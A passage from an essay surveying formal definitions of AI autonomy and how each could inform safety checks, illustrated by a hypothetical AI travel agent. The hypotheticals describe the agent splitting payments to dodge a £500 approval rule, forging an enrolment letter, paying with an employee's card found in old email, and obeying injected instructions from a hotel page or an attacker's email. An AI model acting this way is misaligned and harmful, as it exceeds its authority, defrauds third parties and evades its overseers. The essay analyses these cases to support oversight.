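unless the manager approves more. The filter in the program that splits the cost enforces only

*p*ᵢ ≤ 500 for every *i*,

which allows a trip with *n* payments to cost as much as £500 × *n*. The diagram contains nothing that favours one condition over the other.

The objection succeeds against this diagram but does little to show that anyone needs a formal definition of autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno's definition, for example, classes both programs as agents that are not autonomous. Counting how often the agent asks for help separates them and ranks the program that splits the cost as more autonomous. But it gives that program the same score as a harmless one that finds a package for £480 and has no reason to ask. The condition on total spending separates the two programs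 reliably, and an English sentence can express it: "The agent must get the manager's approval before the total cost of a trip exceeds £500."

The case against prose is therefore different from the case against diagrams. *The Next Turn of the Spiral* is an essay on "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and a language model writes it. The essay holds that English can be as precise as any programming language. But English also permits imprecision. If someone tells the model to "encrypt the user's password", it chooses the algorithm, how to handle keys and how to respond to errors from patterns in its training data, and the user may not discover a bad choice until much later.

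Similarly, someone who gives a coding model the four-box diagram may get the program that splits the cost. A careful human programmer might ask whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole trip, but the model may pick one without comment. A vague description is therefore more dangerous when the program can be written without anyone noticing the gap.

### What diagrams and code can settle

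The four-box diagram has no arrow directly from the planner to action, so it does rule out programs in which the planner can use the card without going through the filter. This restriction is useful because a reviewer who knows that every payment passes through the filter can concentrate on what happens there.

Some diagrams determine behaviour much more fully. An engineer can calculate the current in a simple circuit from its diagram, because every symbol stands for a component that obeys a known law. The boxes in the travel agent's diagram have no such laws. Their loose meaning causes the trouble, and prose or symbols can have the same fault.

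Designers also use rough diagrams to work out what to require. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Requirements Engineering* describes informal modelling with sketches, along with a method in which designers work through scenarios to find obstacles. An obstacle is a potential outside problem that the system will have to handle, and each one suggests a goal of avoiding it or repairing the damage. If the company's designers had asked what the agent would do about a £560 package, they would probably have found that the diagram allows two answers. They could then have added the condition on total spending. However, the method only finds obstacles in scenarios that somebody thinks of.

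Sloman's own three-layer architecture shows how much a loose sketch can suggest. The reactive layer responds immediately to triggers, like a reflex. The deliberative layer builds and compares possible plans before acting on any of them, which can avoid much dangerous experimenting. An agent making *K* choices from *N* kinds of step faces about *N*ᴷ combinations, or a million for six choices among ten kinds. The third layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors the deliberation and might detect that the agent is wasting time on an unsolvable problem.

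Sloman suggests that once the deliberative layer has worked out a solution, the solution can move to the reactive layer, as seems to happen when people learn to drive. If a designer built an AI travel agent this way, a supervisor who reads its plans might have only one chance to spot a forged letter of enrolment, because after that the agent could produce forgeries routinely, without making a plan.

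Sloman also expects the upper layers to receive simplified and possibly misleading information about the lower ones, much as senior managers do in a large organisation. An agent's report that it kept to its budget could therefore be wrong even if nothing in the agent aims to deceive. Sloman was writing about human-like minds, and a designer would have to test a particular AI agent to find out whether it has either problem. But the designer can see both possibilities in a three-part sketch without defining autonomy.

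A defender of the design approach can also point out that Sloman and Beaudoin want to go beyond diagrams and build programs, which are exact. The two travel agents differ as soon as someone writes the code for their filters, and anyone can run that code to see what each will do with a £560 package.

This reply depends on having the code, and Sloman admits that his group's implementations "inevitably lag far behind the speculation". His 1996 paper does not describe a complete working architecture, so much of what he says about minds was still open to the objection at the time.

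A program is formal, so in principle it could serve as its own specification, but Northeastern University's *Implementations as Formal Specifications* calls this a really bad idea. Such a program would be correct by definition, however badly it failed at its purpose. By that standard, the travel agent that splits the cost contains no error. The program's accidental features would also become requirements. If it happens to buy the flight before the room, a later version that books the room first would count as faulty, even though the company doesn't care about the order.

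*Implementations are not specifications* (Cooper and Guest, 2014) makes a similar point about computer models of the mind. It responds to Addyman and French (2012), who urged researchers to make their models more accessible, with interfaces that non-specialists could use. Cooper and Guest agree that researchers should share models as freely as data, but warn that a model that embodies a theory generally also contains implementation assumptions. They recommend specification, replication and experimentation to deal with this.

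One way to replicate a model is to have another programmer rebuild it from the description alone. If her version behaves differently, either she has made a mistake or the description has left out something important. If the company gave its four-box diagram to two programmers, it might well get back the two programs described above and discover the gap in the diagram before the agent had spent anything.

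The same test would apply to the nursemaid. When two reports arrive together, a program on a single processor has to handle one first. If the babies' survival depended on the order, Beaudoin and Sloman would have to decide whether the order was part of their theory of motivation or only a feature of the code.

Cooper and Guest's warning shows that running code is not enough, because a tester also needs a statement of what the program was supposed to do. That statement doesn't have to be mathematical. The English sentence about approval for the total cost of a trip is a specification, and the program that splits the cost violates it. An agent could also record the outward and return journeys separately and spend £500 on each. If people disagreed about whether those journeys counted as one trip, a formal definition of "trip" might help, but they would not need one of "autonomy".

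Formal specification has also been rarer in engineering than its advocates hoped. In a 2011 note on *A Historical Perspective on Requirements* (1997), Ian Alexander wrote that formal methods "still remain mostly academic". He thought the main focus should have been goals and the trade-offs between goals and architecture. His remark, which describes engineering practice fifteen years ago, suggests that people could build large systems without formal specifications, but it isn't evidence that those systems were safe.

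### What "proto-scientific" means

People use the word "proto-scientific" both to dismiss work like Sloman's and to defend it. Critics mean that it does not yet contain a theory that an experiment could refute. Defenders can agree, and reply that a young field has to start somewhere, as chemistry did with alchemy.

Sloman accepted much of the criticism in advance. He wrote in 1996 that researchers knew little about the range of possible architectures, and that all such work, including his own, had to remain exploratory and speculative for now. He also thought most writing about consciousness was of dubious value because it was not based on an implementable theory of the architecture. That standard is stricter than requiring clear prose, and his own sketch only partly meets it.

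The comparison with alchemy is weaker than it sounds because alchemy is a favorable example, having led to chemistry. Astrologers also made detailed observations for centuries, but astrology did not become a science. A defender of the work needs some sign that it is improving, and the best candidate is that its concepts have changed to fit awkward cases.

The strength of a motive is an example. In his recent essay, Beaudoin distinguishes insistence, which is how persistently a motivator competes for attention, from intensity, which is how strongly it pushes the agent to act. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be repeatedly interrupted by a thought of harming someone she loves, which horrifies her and which she has little or no inclination to act on. Snatching a hand away from a hot stove is almost the reverse, since the push to act is very strong but may not hold the person's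 attention afterwards. A single measure of strength can't describe the intrusive thought, because it would have to be high to explain why the thought keeps interrupting her and low to explain why she doesn't act on it.

The distinction could help people who supervise AI agents. If they read an agent's written reasoning, they will easily notice a harmful idea that keeps coming up and never leads to anything, but they could miss a harmful action that the agent takes without writing about it. However, Beaudoin uses his cases to illustrate the distinction and reports no prediction that could have turned out false. The finer concepts are progress of a kind, but he offers no experiment to show that they are the right ones.

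Beaudoin's favourite comparison is with biology, which advanced through theories of metabolism, heredity and evolution rather than through debate about the meaning of "life". The comparison also works for preventing harm, since vaccines protect people from viruses even though biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. But modern vaccines go through large trials before doctors rely on them, and the design-oriented theory of minds has had no comparable testing. A company can use an unfinished theory to decide where to look for problems, but not as a reason to believe that it has found them all.

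### How Turing defended a definition

The best-known success of formal definition in computing relied heavily on informal argument. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. If someone had found one, mathematicians could have recognised it without a general definition of "procedure", just as they had used Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers for over two thousand years without one. To prove that no such procedure exists, Alan Turing had to know what all possible procedures have in common.

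In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing approached the problem by describing a person who calculates with pencil and paper. He treated the paper as a long strip of squares, with one symbol in each. She can use only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can see immediately, for example, whether two very long rows of nines have the same length. Turing argued that she also needs only finitely many states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to distinguish.

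Her next step depends on her state of mind and the symbols in front of her. She can break her work into steps so simple that in each one she changes at most one symbol, shifts her attention by a limited distance, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. A machine with a finite table of rules can take the same steps. Turing concluded that such a machine could calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules, and he used this definition to show that no procedure can do what Hilbert and Ackermann had asked.

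No theorem could prove that Turing's definition of computability was right, because "what a person can calculate by following rules" was not a mathematical expression. Turing admitted that all the arguments for it were "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". He supported the definition by showing that his machines can compute large classes of familiar numbers, and by outlining a proof that it was equivalent to one Alonzo Church had proposed shortly before. Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal unconvincing, but Turing's analysis persuaded him.

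So prose did something here that formal notation could not. But unlike four labelled boxes, Turing's prose gave a definite limit at each step and usually a reason for it, so a reader who disagreed could identify exactly which limit she rejected. The case also counts against treating Beaudoin's remark about definitions as a general rule, since most of the theory of computation came after Turing's definition and builds on it. Beaudoin could reply that the description of the person with the pencil was already a small theory, and that the machine summarised it.

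Turing needed his definition because he was making a claim about every possible procedure. Someone who wants to prove that no autonomous agent could be both useful and safe might need a definition of autonomy for the same reason. A company that wants to know whether its AI travel agent keeps to a budget is closer to Euclid's position, because it can examine that one system without knowing what all autonomous agents have in common.

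Turing also had the advantage that mathematicians already agreed on many clear examples of mechanical procedures, and that independent attempts to define the idea turned out to be equivalent. There is no similar agreement about autonomy, so anyone who defines it formally has to say which sense of the word she means, and then argue in ordinary language that her definition captures it.

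## Definitions built from goals, decisions and dependence

Luck and d'Inverno define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals. Other researchers define autonomy by whom an agent depends on, how much say it has in a decision, whether it chooses partly at random, or whether it acts on coherent reasons. Whether the company's travel agent counts as autonomous depends on the definition, and so does which parts of it an engineer would focus on.

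### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

In *Structuring a Z Specification to Provide a Formal Framework*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) complain of "terminological chaos" around agency and autonomy. They want a formal framework that gives common terms precise and readable meanings, lets people describe and compare different designs, and provides a base for more detailed concepts. They also want to stay close to working programs, which is one reason they use Z.

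A definition in Z is called a schema. It lists the parts of a thing and then, after a vertical bar, any conditions on those parts. In slightly simplified notation, the three main schemas are:

*Object* = [ *capableof*: set of actions; *attributes*: set of attributes ]

*Agent* = [ *Object*; *goals*: set of goals | *goals* ≠ ∅ ]

*AutonomousAgent* = [ *Agent*; *motivations*: set of motivations | *motivations* ≠ ∅ ]

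An attribute is any perceivable feature of the world, and an action is an event that changes the state of the world. A goal is a set of attributes describing a state of affairs to bring about. Each schema includes the one above it, so every autonomous agent is an agent and every agent is an object.

Luck and d'Inverno define "agent" broadly enough to include a coffee cup. The cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves her goal, and it becomes a mere object again when nobody is using it. They mean "agent" in the sense of something that acts for someone else, and don't think the cup itself wants anything. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea on a café table has to decide whether it is still a customer's agent before he clears it away.

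If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end the chain with autonomous agents, whose goals come from their own motivations. Their example is a factory robot with motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low and of pausing when it is about to overheat.

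The travel agent's only goal is adopted from the company, so it is not autonomous. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) call this a server-agent, and the cup is one too.

This verdict does not make the travel agent safe. The schemas put only one restriction on which actions an agent may select, which is that it must be capable of them:

*agentactions*(*goals*, *view*, *environment*) ⊆ *capableof*,

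where *view* is what the agent perceives. An agent that can write documents and send emails is capable of forging a letter of enrolment. Nobody should expect these schemas to rule that out, since Luck and d'Inverno designed them to classify systems, but it means that "not autonomous" can't serve as a safety certificate.

Lack of autonomy can itself be dangerous. In the 1998 paper, an autonomous agent adopts someone else's goal only if that serves its own motivations, so other agents have to persuade it. A server-agent has no such choice. The schema for giving it another goal requires that it is a server-agent and that the goal is new to it, but doesn't restrict who can give the goal. If the travel agent worked like this, it would book a flight to Rio for a fraudster who emailed a request. The company could make it refuse such requests by giving it a list of authorised people, without giving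 it motivations.

### Is "motivation" defined or only named?

In Z, a "given set" is a type declared without describing its members. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems*, declare motivations this way and explicitly leave open how a particular system might represent them. Geometry also leaves "point" undefined, but its axioms specify a great deal about how points behave. The 1995 schemas, by contrast, let motivations influence what an agent perceives and does, but require little more than that there be at least one motivation.

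In the more detailed English definition, a motivation is a desire or preference that influences how an agent pursues its goals and can give it new ones. This explains motivation by its effects but doesn't specify what counts as a desire.

The 1998 paper fills part of the gap. It represents a motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed or can vary, as hunger does with time since the last meal. The agent has a store of known goals and a function that scores any set of them by how much achieving it would satisfy the agent's motivations, and the agent adopts the highest-scoring set.

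Suppose the travel agent has a drive to become better at booking, and its store contains two goals that it isn't yet pursuing. Studying cancellations scores 6 and tidying up old records scores 2, but together they score only 5 because the agent would have to split its time between them. The agent therefore adopts only the goal of studying cancellations, and may start buying tickets in order to cancel them.

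An autonomous agent can also drop goals by the same kind of calculation, including goals it adopted from other people. If the company's £500 limit existed only as one of the agent's goals, the agent could drop it whenever doing so best satisfied its motivations, but a limit at the bank would still apply.

The paper defines the scoring function as one that takes motivations and goals and returns a number, but it does not say how to calculate the number. That is reasonable in a general framework, because different designs can calculate it differently, but it leaves the boundary of autonomy unclear. An ordinary planner also scores possible subgoals, for example by how much money each would save. One could describe a preference for cheap trips as a motivation, which would make the travel agent autonomous.

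Luck and d'Inverno answer that motivations are "non-derivative", so a preference that merely serves the company's goal does not qualify as a motivation. But this condition appears in their English text and not in the schemas. The English text also contains a different test near the end of the 1995 conference paper, where they write that software agents' autonomy depends on whether they can function independently of their users and modify their goals as circumstances change. A travel agent that works all night and replaces "book the morning flight" with "book the evening flight" might well pass this test.

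The framework gives "motivation" meaning through its role in producing goals, but the part of the definition that decides hard cases is still in prose.

### Autonomy from someone, about something

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation. An agent can be autonomous from its environment, in that stimuli don't simply determine its behaviour, or from other agents. He also separates executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, make the relation more specific by defining it for a particular resource and goal. An agent that isn't autonomous from others, or from its environment, in that respect depends on them.

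The basic statement is that agent *X* is autonomous from agent *Y* about goal *B*. "The travel agent is autonomous" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out *Y* and *B*. The travel agent may be autonomous from the employee about choosing a flight but depend on the company to pay for it.

*Bounded autonomy* (2007) summarises the idea of dependence from a book by Conte and Castelfranchi. An agent depends on a resource if it needs the resource for some action towards one of its goals, and on another agent if it needs that agent to do something. One way to make "needs" exact is to consider all the plans by which an agent *X* could achieve a goal *B*. *X* is autonomous from another agent *Y* about *B* if at least one of those plans includes no action by *Y* and uses nothing that *Y* controls.

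On this reading, a program can become more autonomous without any change to its code. If the manager has to type in a card number to pay, the agent depends on her for every booking. It no longer needs her for this once the company stores the number in the agent's browser. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly point out that organisations reduce an agent's autonomy in some ways but can also increase it by supplying powers and resources. A laboratory that measures a model's autonomy before release therefore measures it only in the laboratory's own setting.

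Luck and d'Inverno would call an agent's ability to achieve goals without help independence rather than autonomy. The disagreement matters less to a company that wants to prevent harm, because it needs to know both where an agent's goals come from and what the agent can achieve without help.

Castelfranchi also describes a "double filter" that protects an agent's control over its own mind by limiting outside influence on its beliefs as well as its goals. One of its principles is that promises and threats can't change what an agent believes. If a hotel offers someone £100 to say that it has a sea view, the offer gives her no reason to think that it does. This principle describes a well-designed cognitive agent, so an engineer would have to test whether her own system follows it.

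### Shares in a decision

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, start from the common idea that autonomy is freedom from intervention. They point out that no agent is completely free from it, and they distinguish three kinds: changing the agent's environment, influencing its beliefs, and taking part in deciding which goals and subgoals it will pursue. They treat freedom from the last kind as the main dimension of autonomy. An agent's degree of autonomy about a goal is the degree to which other agents stay out of deciding how to pursue it.

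They assess autonomy separately for each goal, which settles an old argument about whether a thermostat is autonomous. It keeps a room within a temperature range without help but doesn't choose the range, so people who disagree about its autonomy are disagreeing about which of those two goals matters more.

Luck and colleagues describe how Barber and Martin earlier turned this into a measure. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that only takes orders has none, and one that shares the decision has less autonomy the more agents take part. On the simplest reading, each of *n* agents sharing a decision equally has autonomy 1/*n*.

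Suppose the travel agent chooses flights alone and rooms together with the employee. It shares decisions about overspending with the employee and the manager, and has no say in setting the budget. Its scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, which average about 0.46. A company that cares mostly about budgets might weight the last score 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, which lowers the average to about 0.18. Barber and Martin expect people to argue about such weights, but consider this an improvement because people would be arguing about the right thing.

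The scores for individual goals can also be misleading. Suppose the agent and the manager share decisions about overspending, so the agent scores 1/2. The score is the same whether a payment needs approval from both of them or from just one, because the number of participants doesn't change. But the manager can stop a £560 booking only if both must approve it.

The measure also counts other programs as participants. If four software agents decide by majority vote which trips to book, each has an autonomy of only 1/4, even though no person has any influence. A regulator who capped each agent's autonomy at 1/4 could unintentionally encourage companies to deploy agents in groups.

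Classifying an intervention may be harder than counting participants. For example, a hotel's website might contain the hidden sentence "All guests must also buy the premium package." If the agent takes this as a fact about the hotel, the hotel has influenced its beliefs but not its autonomy. If the agent takes it as an order, the hotel has intervened in its choice of goals. Barber and Martin suggest classifying each interaction by its main effect, but they admit this may require knowing how the agent works internally.

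### Choosing partly at random

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, also rejects the question of whether an agent as a whole is autonomous, but he defines autonomy through attributes rather than through other agents. He considers autonomy too vague for any single model to capture fully. Attributes are simpler. One can always say, for instance, whether a program has mobility, the ability to move between computers. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose among several ways of using that attribute, its inputs don't fully determine the choice, and it can change the choice while running.

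Sanchis built an agent that moves around a network of Linux machines, collects the names of users logged in on each, and emails the results to its owner. It can pick the next machine at random or make a round trip. One part of the program selects a policy by fixed rules. A second part then keeps that policy, replaces it with random movement, or selects an "empty" policy that ends the agent's run, each with a set probability. The agent is autonomous with regard to mobility but not perception, for which it has only one policy, and a thermostat isn't autonomous at all.

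He argues that the agent needs both fixed rules and random choice, because it would be a simple program with only the rules and chaotic with only random choice. The randomness is supposed to free the agent from repeated outside command, since nobody can rely on the same inputs to produce the same behaviour.

Randomness probably doesn't add anything worth calling autonomy. Many programs calculate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed. By Sanchis's definition, whether an agent that uses such numbers is autonomous depends on whether the seed counts as an input. If it does, the agent is fully determined and so not autonomous. Language models raise a similar problem, because they usually choose each word partly at random and their operators can turn the randomness off. A travel agent that sometimes pays immediately and sometimes asks first might then always pay immediately.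 By the same definition, it would have lost its autonomy over payment, but the company would be worse off.

### Acting on coherent reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that definitions like Luck and d'Inverno's describe mere independence. A machine that is independent in this sense may be dangerous, as in their example of a caregiver robot that puts its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. They draw on Immanuel Kant to argue that a truly autonomous machine could not be unethical.

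Hooker and Kim begin by distinguishing behaviour from action. A hiccup has a physical cause but no reason, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can be explained both by what happens in the brain and by the person's belief that it might work. They call behaviour an autonomous action only if it can have both kinds of explanation. The reasons needn't be good, but they must be coherent, because incoherent reasons don't explain anything. Hooker and Kim then claim that ethical principles are simply conditions for reasons to be coherent, which would mean that an unethical act is not an autonomous action.

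The most important of these conditions is their generalisation principle. Reasons that justify an action for one agent justify it for any agent to whom they apply, so an agent must be able to believe consistently that everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. The travel agent forges a letter because a student discount would bring the trip within budget. If every booking agent with that reason forged a letter, airlines would stop trusting the letters and the forgery would no longer get the discount, so it fails the test.

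The principle doesn't forbid all deception. Office workers in Amsterdam lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank's family was hiding. They wanted to avoid tipping off the police, and would have succeeded even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed nobody.

An agent that wants to destroy the system of student discounts could still pass the test with the forged letter, because its aim would succeed sooner if everyone with that aim forged letters. To rule out the forgery, Hooker and Kim would have to rely on another of their principles, which forbids an agent to adopt a plan that it should expect to interfere with someone else's. The forgery interferes with the airline's plan to give discounts only to students. That principle depends on the claim that anyone who overrides another agent's plans endorses others overriding her own. An agent that doesn't mind having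 its plans overridden would need a further reason to accept the principle.

The main objection is that the account makes autonomous machines safe by definition, because a robot that hurts someone unethically counts as not acting autonomously. The original concern was machines that act without human control, and reclassifying them doesn't make them less common. Hooker and Kim anticipate a version of this objection, that they offer no engineering solution, and reply that the first step is "a more sophisticated concept of autonomy" rather than more sophisticated engineering.

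The reply has some force, because their concept tells engineers what to build. A truly autonomous machine would have to produce a reason for each action and test it against the principles. They say a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it, so a travel agent that merely outputs "send the letter" would not qualify. But the concept gives no protection until someone can build such a machine, which they call "an extremely daunting challenge", and distinguish it from one that only produces respectable reasons.

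### What a safety engineer could check

Luck and colleagues conclude that it matters little what people call autonomy, provided they get the robustness and flexibility they want. They also warn that goal-generating autonomy could be very dangerous in tank or missile control, and that other kinds of control may suit safety-critical systems better. An engineer can likewise use each definition to identify useful checks without deciding which definition is right.

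Using Luck and d'Inverno's framework, she would look for the part of the travel agent that produces goals. In the 1998 version, the agent draws every goal it generates from a store of known goals, so she could read through the store and delete the dangerous ones. This works only if the system has such a store. A trained neural network might not have one she can read, and she would then have to watch for purchases that no assigned trip explains.

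Castelfranchi's relation suggests testing what an agent depends on by taking resources away. In a simulation, a tester could block the company card and see whether the agent still manages to book a flight. If it does, perhaps by using the employee's own card number from an old email, the company does not control payment as it thought. If it doesn't, the tester has learned only that the agent found no other way on that occasion.

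To apply Barber and Martin's measure, she would check the records of who takes part in each decision. She could confirm that a person has a share in every decision to spend more than £500. She should also record who can block a payment, because the score leaves that out.

Someone assessing an agent can use Sanchis's definition as a checklist of attributes. They might let the agent choose among several policies for selecting flights but want it to have no choice about whether to copy itself. They could test for randomness by running the agent many times on identical inputs. But if it follows a harmful policy in 1% of runs, independently each time, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the policy won't appear in a hundred runs.

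Hooker and Kim's account is the only one of the five that bears directly on whether forging the letter is wrong. The engineer could ask the agent for the reason behind each action and test whether it generalises, but a reason can pass because it is too narrow. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance whose designer wants it to use its siren for non-emergency patients to save time. This fails as a general rule because other drivers would start ignoring sirens. The designer instead writes hundreds of rules, each for one route at one time of day, and every rule passes because it applies so rarely. To catch this, the engineer would have to change the time and the route and see whether the siren still sounds.

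## Definitions built from information and causation

Applying the definitions of Luck and d'Inverno or of Hooker and Kim requires first finding motivations or reasons inside a system, and a trained neural network has no labels for either. Other researchers start from what an observer can record, such as a system's state at each moment, its surroundings, and how both change when somebody intervenes. Their definitions use probability theory and causal models, so a computer can in principle calculate a system's autonomy.

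### How well a system's past predicts its future

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of autonomy in a working paper, which they published in 2008 as *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*. Suppose an observer knows what a system's environment has been doing and wants to predict the system's next state. The more it helps her to know the system's present state as well, the more autonomous the system is. If *S*ₙ is the state of the system at step *n* and *E*ₙ is the state of the environment, the measure is

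*I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ | *E*ₙ, *E*ₙ₋₁, …).

This is the mutual information between the present state and the next one, calculated separately for each possible history of the environment and then averaged. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives a shorter version that uses only the environment's current state:

*I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ | *E*ₙ) = *H*(*S*ₙ₊₁ | *E*ₙ) − *H*(*S*ₙ₊₁ | *S*ₙ, *E*ₙ).

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 and a certain outcome has 0. The formula starts with the observer's uncertainty about the next state when she knows only the environment, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when she also knows the system's own state.

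This is easy to work out for three machines that each consist of a single light. The environment is a stream of fair coin flips, and the blinking light starts on or off at random.

| What the light does at each step | Uncertainty, knowing the environment | Uncertainty, also knowing the light | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the latest flip | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flips a fair coin of its own | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
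| Switches from on to off or back | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The coin-flipping light's score of zero is an improvement on Sanchis's definition, because a system gets no credit for randomness alone. The blinking light's score comes partly from its random start. If the observer knew that the light had started on, she could work out every later state by counting, and the score would fall to zero even though the light behaved the same way.

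Systems with a lot of memory can score high on this measure. A digital clock that starts at a random second of the day has 86,400 possible states and predicts its own next state perfectly, so it scores log₂ 86,400, or about 16.4 bits. In a 2009 research report, Bertschinger describes a close relationship between memory and autonomy measured this way.

These results make the measure hard to use for safety. A program that executes whatever command an attacker sends it works in the same way as the light that copies its environment, so it scores zero however much damage the commands do. A regulator who set a maximum score might therefore ban the clock and allow the hijacked program. Lowering the score could even make an agent more dangerous. An AI travel agent that keeps the manager's spending limit in memory uses its own state to decide what to do next. If it lost the limit and obeyed the latest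 email, it would score lower and be easier to steal from.

However, the formula treats the manager and the attacker as parts of one environment. An engineer could separate them and measure how strongly text from strangers affects the agent's actions, given the manager's instructions. But she couldn't require that influence to be zero, because the agent has to read prices on websites that strangers control.

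The full formula prevents one evasion that the shorter version allows. Suppose the attacker's program stores the last two commands and executes the older one. An observer who knows only the latest command is uncertain about the older one but could learn it from the program's present state, so the shorter formula assigns the program 1 bit of autonomy just because it delays commands. The full formula correctly assigns zero, because anyone who knows the whole history of commands can predict the program completely.

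Both formulas go wrong when a system affects its environment. If the blinking light is the only lamp in a room and the environment includes the room's brightness, the brightness shows whether the light is on, and the score drops from 1 bit to 0. Ay and colleagues say that their measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment at all. When the system has full control, they recommend ignoring the environment and using *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ), which returns the lamp's score to 1 bit.

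Most agents are somewhere in between, where the two versions can also disagree in the other direction. For example, suppose a light changes whenever someone presses a button, which happens at random half the time. The light's present state alone doesn't help predict its next state, so the version that ignores the environment gives 0. The version that takes the button into account gives 1 bit. The light and the button determine the result together, and the mathematics does not settle how much of it to attribute to each. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) makes the related criticism that measures based on correlations over time cannot separate the system's contribution from the environment's.

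To calculate the measure for an AI travel agent built on a language model, a tester would have to simplify the agent's state drastically. If the state includes thousands of words of notes and messages, the agent will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, so nobody can estimate the probabilities from records. The tester could instead classify each step as searching, booking, paying or waiting, and record only whether a new message had arrived. That is practical, but an agent that went through the four stages in a fixed order could score up to 2 bits for its routine. The measure captures a statistical kind of self-determination, which is one part of autonomy, but it doesn't capture agency, since neither the clock nor the light is trying to do anything.

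*Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) offers a version that is easier to calculate. It adapts Granger causality, a method that tests whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. The company could predict a travel agent's daily spending first from recent fares alone, and then from recent fares and the agent's past spending. The usual score is the natural logarithm of the first prediction's error variance divided by the second's. If including past spending cut the error variance from 400 to 100, the agent would score ln 4, or about 1.39.

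Barnett, Barrett and Seth connect this method with information theory in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. When the data follow a normal distribution, Seth's score and the conditional mutual information should therefore rank systems in the same order. Seth tested his measure on simulated predators and prey. A company could easily apply it to numerical records of a language model agent, but the score would rise if the agent habitually spent more on Mondays, and it would not detect a forged letter.

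### Boundaries that leak

All these measures assume somebody has already decided where the system ends and its environment begins. AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tries to define that boundary mathematically in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world at each time *t* into four parts. The viscera *V* are the inside of the system, and the environment *E* is everything outside it. Between them is a boundary with an active part *A*, through which the system acts, and a passive part *P*, through which it perceives. For the travel agent, *V* might be its model and private memory, *A* the messages and payments it sends, and *P* its inbox and the web pages it has opened.

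A set of variables is a Markov blanket if, once an observer knows their values, the inside tells her nothing more about the outside and vice versa. Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because it has separate channels for perception and action, and approximate because real boundaries leak. He measures the leaks with two quantities. Infiltration is

*I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ),

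the information that reaches the inside or the actions of the system without going through its perceptions. Exfiltration is

*I*(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ),

the information that gets out without going through its actions. Critch then combines the values for different times, for example by averaging them. The electronic device whose internal signals leaked by radio had an exfiltration problem. A virus that gets into someone's body is an example of infiltration in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that explains Critch's idea in simpler terms.

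An intact boundary doesn't make the travel agent safe. If an attacker emails it an instruction to buy gift cards and it complies, the infiltration is zero because the instruction came in through the inbox, which is part of *P*. A reader of the simplified post pointed out that knowing you can be hijacked only through the expected route doesn't help much. The formula also counts some useful interference as infiltration. If the manager stops the agent by deleting its memory, she changes its inside without going through its perceptions. She could stop an agent with a perfect boundary only by sending it a message, which it might ignore.

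Critch does not treat every boundary crossing as a violation. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey opens its membrane through its own decision-making, Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary. Similarly, a travel agent might have a procedure for accepting corrections from the manager. A correction the manager made through that procedure would respect the agent's boundary, but a stranger's edit would not. This distinction could help define an agent, but whether it can support a rule for safe behaviour is a separate question.

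Critch's full definition requires a system to have a boundary and to make decisions that keep both the boundary and the decision process going. A bacterium could meet the second condition, but a travel-booking agent that shuts itself down after each booking would not. A decision rule takes the system's internal state, actions and perceptions, and gives probabilities for its next internal state and actions. The rule fits well if it predicts what the system does, even if the system decides badly. Critch avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often not very agentic. His definition describes things that keep themselves separate from their surroundings. This may be necessary for some kinds of autonomy, but it isn't the same as working unattended or choosing one's own goals.

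No one could calculate infiltration exactly for a language model agent, because *E* includes every detail of the rest of the world. But engineers design software's connections, unlike a bacterium's, so they can list the ways data could reach the agent's memory and close the ones they don't want, without estimating any probabilities.

### Agents that move and change

Suppose a scientist models a meadow as a grid of small cells and wants to find the boundary of a grasshopper. She can choose a ring of cells around it, but when the grasshopper jumps, the ring surrounds only grass. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) generalized this problem into an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in a causal diagram, but the location of an agent's matter changes over time, depending on what the agent does.

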